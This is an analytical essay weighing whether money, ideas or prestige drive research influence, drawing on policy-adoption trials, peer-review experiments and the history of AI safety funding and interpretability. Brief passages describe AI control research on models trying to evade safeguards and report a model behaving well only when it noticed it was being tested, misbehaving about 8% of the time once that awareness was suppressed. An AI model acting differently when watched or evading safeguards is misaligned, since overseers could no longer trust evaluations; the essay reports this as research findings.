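Some people close to the funders think the funders have plenty of money and too little to spend it on. The online essay *We Are Always Talent/Idea Constrained* grew out of a conversation with staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) about how hard it is to turn money into results. It argues that most ideas are bad, and that most good ones lack people able to carry them out. On this view, money helps only by enlarging a project that already works. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so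 someone with a good plan and a good team shouldn't need to wait for another sympathetic billionaire.

The essay's main example of success is GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar. Two people started it with little money, and their rough early research was good enough that a billionaire couple decided to use it to guide their giving. The essay's cautionary example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave lavishly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. According to the essay, the money went out quickly in the hope that good projects would appear, and relatively few did.

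Neither example is very strong, and the essay gives no data for either. GiveWell is famous because it succeeded, and nobody has a list of equally good projects that no billionaire read about. FTX's main grant programme opened in February 2022 and closed nine months later when the exchange collapsed, too soon for most research to produce results.

A more basic objection is that "worth funding" depends on who is judging. In an AI safety dispute the essay mentions, Open Philanthropy mostly paid for technical research on current models and for policies that the industry could accept. Its critics thought this far too weak to prevent human extinction. They wanted to warn the public and stop frontier development, which the essay calls a long shot. A funder that rejects such a campaign may honestly report a shortage of good projects, even though the campaigners believe theirs is good and can't get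 it funded.

A sudden increase in a funder's budget could help to separate the two explanations. If good projects are scarce, the extra money should go to noticeably worse ones or go unspent. If the funder's taste is the problem, it should find plenty more projects of the kind it already likes, and the kinds it dislikes should stay underfunded. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety are on course to roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, so it has evidently found projects to fund, but it is too early to say how good they are. Its recruiters say that the shortage is of grantmakers. If they are right, some good proposals may be waiting for someone to assess them.

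### Do officials use research?

If good ideas spread on their merits, officials should act on solid evidence when someone shows it to them. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy.

Researchers first asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own towns. The officials could then buy the results of a real study of such a programme, using tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States. They were willing to pay about $36 on average. Those who saw a result moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter of the officials didn't change theirs. They gave larger studies more weight, but less than statistical theory recommends. When one study had almost eleven times as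 many participants as another, the officials gave it less than twice as much weight, by the measure that theory uses.

Changing an estimate on a tablet commits no one to acting on it, so the other experiment looked at what towns did. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. Several trials had found that such letters work. In Peru, for example, a simple letter raised compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, researchers asked local officials whether their towns were sending reminders. In the uninvited group, 32% were, and attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points. If the invitation worked only through attendance, it raised the use of reminders by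 about 4 points across all the invited towns.

That is a large effect for a 45-minute session and a printed summary, and selection can't explain it because the invitations were random. But the letters were cheap, brought in revenue and had no organised opponents. The session was also prestigious, since the researchers came from well-known universities, including Harvard and Columbia, and worked through an association that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues concede that a plain recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. So officials can fail to adopt a good policy because they don't know about it, and a short talk can change that, at least where nobody stands to lose.

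*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) reports a less encouraging result from American cities. It followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that uses psychology to improve public services. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter, such as a demand for an unpaid traffic fine, to see which got more people to pay. Conditions strongly favoured adoption, since the cities had helped design the letters, their lawyers had approved them, and the evidence came from their own residents. From 2021 the researchers asked every department whether it had used any of the tested versions since its trial. Only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%, had led to adoption.

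A later brief, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues' *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), sets the results beside the predictions of 118 researchers and practitioners:

| Type of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit, or a negative effect | 11% | 25% |
| Benefit, but not statistically significant | 23% | 25% |
| Statistically significant benefit | 47% | 30% |
| Created a new letter or message | 30% | 12% |
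| Changed an existing letter or message | 41% | 67% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt a letter that had failed as one that had clearly worked. Adoption depended on whether they had been sending a similar letter before the trial. If they had, somebody already had the job of sending it and only needed to change the wording. Otherwise, somebody had to set up a new routine, and usually nobody did. Cities kept almost none of the new messages, even though two of them had raised the response rate by more than 20 percentage points. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every version that worked.

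Money doesn't explain the gap well either. It was about as large for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, as for letters on paper. When the researchers asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful messages, the employees ranked priority from their leaders above funding and staff, and stronger evidence near the bottom. This points to institutional position, because a manager who decides to send a letter can do more to get it adopted than a better trial can.

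The finding about evidence is less certain than it appears in the table. Only 16 trials had no benefit or a negative effect, and cities adopted 4 of them. With so few trials, a rough calculation shows that the true difference in adoption rates could be anywhere from 20 percentage points in favour of the failures to 30 in favour of the clear successes. Adoption also rose with the size of the benefit, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, although this could be due to chance. When a city adopted one of several tested versions, it chose the most effective one in 5 cases out of 6. Quality may therefore affect which version of a letter a city sends, even if it has little effect on whether the city sends one at all.

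No one assigned the existing letters at random, so departments that already sent them might have differed in other ways. But the gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city and controlled for policy area and staff seniority. They also reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found that the information session seemed to have more effect in towns that were already sending some kind of reminder, though there was another possible explanation for this pattern.

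The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. In Brazil, some mayors heard about an effective policy and others didn't, whereas every American department knew its own results. Hearing about a good idea can therefore make a difference even if further proof adds little. For AI safety, this suggests that a company would more easily adopt a better version of a test it already runs than an equally good test that needs a new team.

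### Would concern about AI have arisen anyway?

People who believe ideas matter more than money can point to AI safety itself. When Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, there was no field to join and very little money. Even in 2015, many of the people who would later matter most had neither wealth nor high office. Chris Olah was working on AI at Google, Amanda Askell was writing a philosophy thesis, and Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. Olah later did more than anyone to found mechanistic interpretability and co-founded Anthropic. Askell shapes the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and Shlegeris co-founded Redwood Research. All three took arguments about AI seriously when most experts did not, well before a large industry existed to reward them for it.

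Such a list is easy to compile afterwards, because it leaves out everyone who made the same bet and had no influence. It also exaggerates how poor the field was. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an early donor to MIRI, and by 2015 Elon Musk was speaking about AI risk at the movement's conferences. Still, neither invented the arguments, and both gave money after hearing them, which at least fits the view that funding follows ideas.

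Sceptics reply that concern would have arisen without any of these people. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) showed dangerous machines long before MIRI existed. Politicians would have asked about the risks once chatbots became good enough to alarm people. Companies would have worked on reliability and interpretability because customers don't want a product that misbehaves or whose workings they can't understand. Geoffrey Hinton's account supports part of this argument. When Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, he said the technology's progress had changed his mind.

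Nobody can rerun history without MIRI, but comparing companies gives some evidence about whether customer demand alone would have produced safety research. If it were enough, companies with similar products and budgets should do similar amounts of this research, and they don't appear to. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both had founders who took the early arguments seriously, have published far more on interpretability than Meta, which had just as much money to spend. These are only a few companies, and they differ in other ways, but the gap is hard to explain by demand alone.

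The reply also works better for some ideas than for others. Any company has a reason to find out why its product makes mistakes, but much less reason to assume that the product might be working against it on purpose. AI control starts from that assumption and studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around the safeguards. Redwood Research pioneered this work, which customers probably would not have asked for. But Redwood did so with grants from Open Philanthropy, so AI control is not an example of an idea that gained influence without funding.

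MIRI's warning about AI spread around the world, but only a small group worked on its research programme, a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act, even as the number of people working on alignment multiplied. This may be because the warning was right and the mathematics was less useful, which would support the view that ideas matter more than money. But money could also explain it, if no rich enough backer funded the mathematics or if companies could not use it.

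The early arguments had another effect that few of their supporters wanted. The claim that superhuman AI would be the most dangerous technology in history implies that it is possible and enormously powerful. Some founders of frontier companies, including OpenAI, found that convincing and set out to build it first. If the arguments led them to do so, then ideas had a great deal of influence, and they helped create the companies whose computing power outside researchers now can't match.

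## The case that prestige decides who is heard

The early arguments about dangerous AI won over several people who went on to found AI companies, but they made little impression on most academics. Perhaps the academics thought the arguments were bad, or perhaps few of them read the arguments carefully because they came from a small institute whose founder, Yudkowsky, never went to university. People who think prestige decides which ideas gain influence suspect that arguments get ignored for this kind of reason all the time, since nobody can check every claim and people therefore look at who is making it.

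Scientists can't read everything. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton reported that any one chemist read about one in 200 articles in chemistry journals. In psychology, even the most popular reports in the main journals reached only about 7% of psychologists within a couple of months of publication.

### When a name is good evidence

Relying on reputation can be rational. Suppose 60% of a famous laboratory's papers are sound, but only 20% of papers by unknown researchers are, and a reader who examines a paper judges it correctly 80% of the time. Of 100 papers from the famous laboratory, 48 of the 60 sound ones will look sound, and so will 8 of the 40 unsound ones. If a paper from that laboratory looks sound, the reader should therefore be 86% confident that it is. If a paper by unknown researchers looks sound, the reader should be only 50% confident, even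 after examining it just as carefully.

If the reader judged correctly 99% of the time, the two figures would be 99% and 96%, and the name would hardly matter. Prestige should therefore have the most influence where quality is hardest to judge. Many claims in AI safety are very hard to judge because they concern AI systems that don't exist yet.

Readers who choose papers by reputation will miss a lot of good work. If a famous laboratory publishes 50 papers a year and 60% are sound, it produces 30 sound papers. If unknown researchers publish 1,000 and 20% are sound, they produce 200. Someone who reads only the laboratory's papers is using their time well, because each one is more likely to be sound, but if everyone does this, nobody finds the 200 sound papers by unknown researchers.

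The habit can also reinforce itself. In a simple model, two equally good researchers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to that researcher's share of the citations so far. Whoever gets the first new citation then has two of the three, and so a two-thirds chance of getting the next. In the long run every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of them ends up with more than three quarters of the citations. If a coin toss decided each citation instead, they would almost certainly end up with nearly equal shares.

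Merton called this pattern the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. His evidence came mostly from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One physicist remembered being irritated early in his career when famous colleagues got credit for things he had also worked out. Later he suspected he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton trusted such accounts because the laureates had gained from the effect and had no grievance.

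Merton also saw a benefit in the Matthew effect. A student's paper might go unread without a famous co-author, so prestige can help a new idea find readers. Prestige can also lead to better work, since recognised scientists get better facilities. This makes the Matthew effect hard to measure, because famous scientists may get more attention partly because their work is better. Interviews can't separate the effect of a scientist's name from the quality of the work, but an experiment can, if it gives people the same work under different names.

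### The same paper under different names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how an author's prominence affects peer review. They used a finance paper that two of them had written together. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so reviewers couldn't prefer one author's institution. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some of those who agreed saw only Smith's name on it, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

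| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

These results come from 313 reviewers whose invitations hadn't named an author, so the name can't have affected who agreed to review. In the reviewers' defence, Smith's record was some evidence that the paper was good. But they also rated its figures and tables higher under Smith's name, even though they could judge those directly.

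The experiment used only one paper, and few researchers differ as much in standing as Smith and Inoua. Reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly on whether to reject the paper, so a name could easily sway the result. The effect might have been smaller for a very good or very bad paper.

In ordinary reviewing, the invitation often names the author. When Huber and colleagues sent such invitations to other reviewers, 39% of those who replied agreed to review the paper if Smith was named, and 29% agreed if Inoua was named. Those who agreed to review Inoua's paper were also more lenient. Inoua's remaining disadvantage compared with an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage was still large.

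*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment across a whole conference on web search and data mining. Four people reviewed each paper, two who could see the authors' names and employers (single-blind review) and two who couldn't (double-blind review). Seeing those details multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. A paper with a 25% chance of a favourable review under double-blind review would therefore have about a 35% chance under single-blind review if it came from a famous author or a top university, and 41% if it came from a top company.

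Reviewers at this conference could ask to review particular papers, and those who saw authors' names asked more often for papers from top institutions. The two pairs of reviewers may therefore have differed in more than whether they could see names. A reviewer who chose a paper because they admired its author's earlier work would probably have liked it even with the name hidden.

Other studies found weaker effects. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, in which hiding names made no significant difference to authors from the top or bottom institutions. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main AI conferences, began hiding names in 2018. Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (2022) compares 5,027 papers from before and after the change. Ratings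 fell for the most cited third of research groups, but seldom by enough to get their papers rejected, and the least cited third did not benefit. Hiding names may also achieve little because, as Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI told Transformer, people in the field have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference.

If authors' names help reviewers recognise good work, reviewers who see them should be better at predicting which work will be published. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports a test of this with 530 conference submissions that went through both kinds of review. Ratings with and without names predicted eventual publication in a journal or conference about equally well. Publication may itself depend on prestige, which should have given the reviewers who saw names an advantage, so this is fairly good evidence that they learned little from the names.

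The same study found a lot of chance in reviewing, since the top-rated submissions under the two systems overlapped by only 40%. In a famous older study, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors and institutions. Editors and reviewers didn't detect nine of them, and the journals rejected eight of those nine. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the real authors' names, so erratic reviewing might explain the rejections just as well as prestige does.

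*The present and future of peer review* points out that small biases can add up to large disparities. Suppose researchers have to get past four selection committees over their careers. If they have a 50% chance at each, 6.3% of them get past all four. If bias lowers that chance to 40%, 2.6% do.

### What a major award adds

A prize sharply divides people who may be almost equally good. Merton's example was the French Academy, which has only 40 seats and never gave one to Descartes, Molière or Proust. He said such people occupied the "41st chair". If prestige matters, winners should go on to get more attention than people who narrowly missed out, even when the winners' work is no better.

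In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tested whether prestige affects how often a scientist's papers are cited. They studied biologists and medical researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators, a great honour in American science. The appointment comes with a large research budget, which might make the winners' later papers better, so they looked at papers published before it. They paired each one with a paper from the same journal and year by a similar scientist who hadn't won, choosing papers with almost the same number of citations before the appointment.

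The award made little difference overall. Papers that were at least two years old when the appointment was made gained almost no extra citations, but papers from the year just before it gained 24 extra citations over the next decade, while control papers averaged 68 in total. Azoulay and colleagues call this effect relatively small because it would move a paper only from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Still, a third more citations seems like a lot for a paper that hasn't changed.

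The effect may have been smaller than the gap between Smith and Inoua because all the scientists in the study were already distinguished, and because researchers who cite a paper have had longer to judge it than a reviewer has. The award helped most where quality was hardest to judge. Its effect was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers that covered new subjects or drew on several fields. Early work on AI safety was new, mixed computer science with philosophy, and mostly appeared outside journals, so prestige might have made an unusually large difference to it.

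### How prestigious departments spread ideas

Prestigious universities might spread their ideas further even if their names impressed nobody, because they train so many of the professors. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) studied 5,032 computer science professors at the 205 American and Canadian departments that award doctorates. Just 18 of those departments had trained half of the professors.

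Morgan and colleagues first asked whether research topics spread between departments through new hires. They searched the titles of papers on five topics and found 241 cases of a topic reaching a new department. In 88 of these, or 37%, the department had hired someone who already worked on the topic. In the rest, an existing professor took it up. In 81% of the 88 hiring cases, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one.

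That last figure is weaker evidence for the power of prestige than it appears. Only about 12% of computer science professors work at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them, so almost anything they bring with them will move down the rankings. The rankings come from hiring data, and Morgan and colleagues chose the order that makes upward moves as rare as possible.

Some departments would also hire a specialist in a topic by coincidence. To allow for this, Morgan and colleagues shuffled the paper titles at random among the professors and counted again:

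| Topic | Adoptions through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computing | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

Hiring mattered for four of the topics but made no significant difference to deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Gaps in the data might have hidden an effect. Deep learning may also have been so obviously useful that professors took it up without waiting for a new colleague to bring it, as people who think ideas spread on their merits would expect.

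None of this shows that an idea spreads further if it starts somewhere prestigious. For that, Morgan and colleagues relied on a simulation that treats an idea like a disease. Each professor forms a link from the department that trained them to the department that employs them. The idea starts in one department and gets a single chance to cross each link. The probability that it crosses represents the idea's quality. Every department that catches the idea can pass it on in the same way.

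Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of spreading directly from a department to each other department where its graduates work. If a department has graduates in 40 others, there is only a 1.5% chance that none of them picks up the idea directly from it. If it has graduates in just two, that chance is 81%. The department with graduates in two others would need an idea with an 88% chance of spreading to each of them to bring that figure down to 1.5%.

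Across the whole network, Morgan and colleagues found that the idea's reach depended roughly on p divided by −log(1 − d), where d is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of universities, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. Their formula implies the following:

| Where the idea starts | p needed to match an idea from the top tenth with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Second tenth | 0.21 |
| Third tenth | 0.34 |
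| Fifth tenth | 0.66 |
| Sixth tenth | 0.87 |
| Seventh tenth or lower | Above 1, so impossible |

The formula is only an approximate fit, and for the bottom tenth it implausibly predicts that ideas never spread. It is also hard to reconcile with another of the study's conclusions, that high-quality ideas circulate widely wherever they start and that prestige mainly helps weaker ones. When Morgan and colleagues let ideas jump to universities that they couldn't reach through hiring, as they might through a conference or social media, this helped the least prestigious universities a little, but the most prestigious kept most of their advantage.

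Nobody in the simulation judges an idea by its source, so the advantage comes entirely from having well-placed graduates. If real professors are also impressed by famous universities, the true advantage is larger. But the simulation assumes that good ideas are equally likely to come from anywhere. If the best universities have better ideas, they deserve some of their influence.

### Outsiders and insiders in AI safety

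AI safety researchers have both faced this kind of suspicion and shown it themselves. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that academics used to view AI safety as suspiciously as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Much of the field's work appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that also hosted posts on stranger subjects, and David Krueger, an AI professor, wrote that this put off some established researchers. When Krueger asked people outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Academics who had never met these people therefore had little except reputation to judge them by.

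However, the field had prestigious supporters. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote about the dangers of AI in 2003, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded a research centre on the subject at Berkeley in 2016. They brought the discussion to mainstream researchers, but according to Krueger most academics weren't won over until quite recently. In the three years to late 2025, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold. Those were also the first three years of ChatGPT, so many applicants had probably seen for themselves what AI could do and didn't need a professor to convince them that it mattered.

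Safety researchers have their own ways of deciding whom to listen to. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, publishes technical work on alignment that anyone can read, but only members can post there directly. The Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who work at or with a handful of organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. Applicants need to earn "significant trust" from existing members, even if they already work on alignment professionally. Everyone else can post on LessWrong, where a moderator may promote their work to the Forum.

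In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher who had co-written summaries of 70 papers complained that the moderators had refused them membership after a "long and opaque process". A reply said that almost every researcher the founders asked while planning the Forum said they wouldn't take part in an open one. These researchers expected most comments from strangers to be bad, and valued a place where somebody had already filtered the comments.

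The rule works like a reader's habit of sticking to work from famous laboratories. It saves members time, but it can hide good work by outsiders, and nobody knows how much. Promoting posts from LessWrong reduces this problem if the moderators notice the good ones. *An Alignment Journal* announces a planned journal that would bring more peer review to the field. The field is so small that reviewers could often guess who wrote a paper, so making review anonymous might not make it much fairer.

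### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been giving much the same warning for years. The statement added no argument or evidence, so it was newsworthy almost entirely because of who had signed it.

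Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the statement by saying that his government was looking at the issue very carefully. But the government had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce a month earlier, and ChatGPT had been alarming people for half a year, so Sunak might have paid the same attention without the statement.

A survey experiment could separate the effect of the names from the effect of the timing. Researchers would show the same warning to three randomly chosen groups, signed by Hinton and Bengio for one group, by unknown professors for another and by no one for the third. Such experiments on AI risk are hard to find, so any claim about how much the signatures changed public opinion is mostly guesswork.

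It was reasonable to take the signatures as some evidence, since Hinton and Bengio understood the technology better than almost anyone. But if the signatories had persuaded one another, hundreds of signatures were weaker evidence than hundreds of independent judgements. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, publicly rejected such warnings. A politician could not have chosen between them on prestige alone.

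Prestige also achieved much less when the request was more demanding. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it, and it made headlines around the world, but no frontier company paused.

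## Whether money leads or follows AI safety research

A research direction needs people who are paid to work on it for years. If funding determines which ideas gain influence, grants should come before papers. If influence depends on the ideas themselves, papers should come first. If it depends on prestige, papers and grants should both increase after someone famous takes up the direction.

The dates of grants and papers can be misleading, however, about whether money led or followed the research. A funder may hear about an idea from a friend and pay for the work before anyone has published anything, so the grant comes first even though the funder was following an idea. Researchers may also pick a subject because they expect funders to like it. The paper then comes before any grant, even though the prospect of money was the reason for writing it.

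### A genealogy of the field

In 2026 one person compiled a genealogy of AI safety from public sources and posted it online. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including papers, new organisations and 79 grants worth about $764 million. The events involve 129 people and organisations and 18 research directions, and every entry has a source and a rating of the compiler's confidence in it. To measure how much attention each direction received, the compiler also searched arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, for terms associated with it:

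| Papers posted | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| AI safety as a whole | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

The bottom row comes from a separate, narrower search, so the other two rows aren't parts of it.

The compiler concludes that money and attention rarely arrive together. Interpretability received $1 million in grants and had about 37 times as many papers as expected from the average number of papers per dollar across research directions. Governance, agent foundations and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check) received more money per paper than average. Evaluations had no recorded grants before 2024 and then received about $97 million, nearly all of it within two years.

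None of the three views predicts such a mixture, but much of it probably comes from how the papers and money were counted. The compiler reports searching recent years more closely than early ones and broadening the search terms each round, which made the number of papers seem to grow faster than it did. A name such as "scalable oversight" may also catch on years after the research begins, which makes the papers seem to come later, relative to the money, than they did. The $764 million combines grants with budgets that governments had only announced. Canada's $36.5 million covers five years and Australia's $19.7 million covers four, and together they make up more than half of the money for evaluations.

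The gaps in the record matter at least as much. The genealogy has no grants for evaluations in 2022 and 2023, but the evaluations team that later became METR was already testing models then, and somebody was paying its staff. Policy researchers often write reports and briefings that never appear on arXiv, so governance would appear to have too much money for the number of papers it produces, however productive its researchers were.

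AI control looks like a clear case of money coming first. Redwood Research received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, and another $6.6 million from FTX's grant programme in 2022, but did not have a worked-out control agenda until 2023. The funders backed a team, and the team found the idea afterwards. AI control might not exist without the money, but a funder with no opinion about control could have had the same effect.

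### The million-dollar research direction

The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, described interpretability as a field that had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. A million dollars wouldn't pay hundreds of researchers for a month, so the field has almost certainly received more than that. If it had grown this much on only $1 million, it would strongly support the view that ideas spread without money.

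Most of the money for mechanistic interpretability did not come through grants. Chris Olah did much of the early work as an employee of Google and then OpenAI. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which sets out the field's unsolved problems, has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from nonprofits and universities. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on one strand of the field, which applies simple interpretability tools to specific safety problems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost between $6 million and $12 million a year.

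The compiler also counted investment separately from grants, which is reasonable because investors expect a return, but either can fund researchers. The start-up Goodfire raised $50 million to work on interpretability. That investment alone would close the apparent gap, since 37 times $1 million is less than $40 million. Some of the $326 million listed under fieldbuilding in the genealogy probably paid for training interpretability researchers too.

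Interpretability got little money from philanthropy but plenty from companies. Those companies don't publish what they spend on it, so outsiders can't tell whether the salaries came before or after the interest in it.

### Two directions with opposite fates

Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners. One of its questions is how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical claim that it hasn't had time to prove. MIRI turned to this work in 2013, when the field had almost no money, and left it in 2024 to concentrate on communications and policy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists ten people in MIRI's agent foundations group and gives 2024 as the year it closed.

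The genealogy's compiler thinks donors lost interest because abstract theory seemed beside the point once companies were building powerful AI from neural networks. Yet this is one of the directions where the compiler found more money than the papers would suggest, though that comparison is also weak because few papers used the direction's name before 2024. According to a commenter on Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), MIRI had once hoped for fundamental scientific progress in understanding intelligence, but Yudkowsky and several others no longer thought it plausible. If the direction's founders gave up on it, donors can hardly be the whole explanation for its decline, though they may explain why so few people took over.

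The opposite happened with learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from an AI system, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the system to give answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others published the best-known early paper on the method in June 2017. Three months earlier, Open Philanthropy had given $30 million in general support to OpenAI, where Christiano worked. Three months is a short time to design, run and write up such experiments, so the research had probably begun before the grant.

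Most of the papers came much later. Their number rose from 43 in 2022 to 275 in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with this method. Arb Research estimates, in a survey Coefficient Giving paid for, that more than 500 people now work on this and related ways of adjusting a model's output, mostly in the companies' product-training teams. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only 620 people in all of technical AI safety, so it must leave out most of those 500. Much of the industry now treats the method as ordinary engineering.

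The idea of training models with human feedback came before most of the money, and it spread because it worked. But it worked best at making chatbots pleasant to use, which helps to sell them. It is less certain whether the method will keep more capable systems safe. Arb Research lists the assumptions this requires, including that deceiving people will be hard for a model without practice. Companies would have had much less reason to fund a method that made future systems safer but did not improve this year's product. The success of human feedback therefore fits the view that money decides which research gains influence about as well as it fits the view that ideas do.

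### Did money inflate interpretability?

Dan Hendrycks believes interpretability got far more attention than its results deserved. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which he and Hiscott published in May 2025, reviews a decade of disappointments. One method highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a model's decision, but the highlights barely changed when researchers set parts of the model to random values. Using another method, researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern didn't hold in a different set of texts. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how a large language model did a single task, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

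Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for more interpretability research, partly because the law requires explanations for some decisions and nobody can yet explain an AI system's decisions. Soon afterwards, Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns were "roughly nonexistent" and that funding should depend on the field's record, not on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. They recommended studying patterns across many neurons at once. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so he wasn't a neutral judge of where the money should go, although the criticism may still be right.

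The genealogy contains hardly any grants for interpretability, so it gives little support to the charge that grantmakers inflated the field. Interpretability also grew more slowly than AI safety as a whole, with yearly papers increasing about 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, compared with almost 11-fold for all AI safety papers. Interpretability's share could still have been too large from the start, and Anthropic's leaders could have inflated it by hiring people.

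A well-known researcher can also attract followers without paying them. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who cited Hendrycks's articles as their own, blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah and called him a close friend of the field's inner circle. This comment was about prestige, whereas the article had blamed company leaders and grantmakers. These three influences would need different remedies. For instance, a new funder could offset a grantmaker's bias but wouldn't stop students from admiring Olah.

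Nanda's group at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then changed its mind and pulled back from them. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that each will match a concept people recognise. The group mainly measured how accurately the features could reproduce the original activity, and Nanda and colleagues now think this taught them little about whether the features were useful. The method often disappointed when they tried it on practical problems. For example, they had predicted that a detector built on these features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't.

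In March 2025 the group gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention only sparse autoencoders in the version of their article on the AI Frontiers website, but in the newsletter version they write that DeepMind turned away from mechanistic interpretability in general. The wider change became public at the end of the year, when the group gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to specific safety problems. Nanda and colleagues didn't say that others should stop the more ambitious work, but in its summary Google DeepMind called on more researchers in companies and universities to make the same change. Prestige may have helped to inflate this line of research earlier, and it will also have helped to shrink it if many researchers follow the call because of DeepMind's reputation.

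Interpretability had some successes too. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, because the model had become good at noticing tests. When the researchers subtracted the internal signal that went with noticing a test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed out that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

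The retreat is fairly good evidence that results matter, because DeepMind could easily have afforded to continue. But Anthropic knew of the same results and carried on, and in May 2026 it published a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the program writing the text may invent thoughts the model never had, and that DeepMind's new approach will favour whatever scores well over whatever explains how models work. Both companies were well funded and had similar evidence, but their leaders had different hopes for the field and drew different conclusions, so neither the evidence nor the budget can have settled the matter alone.

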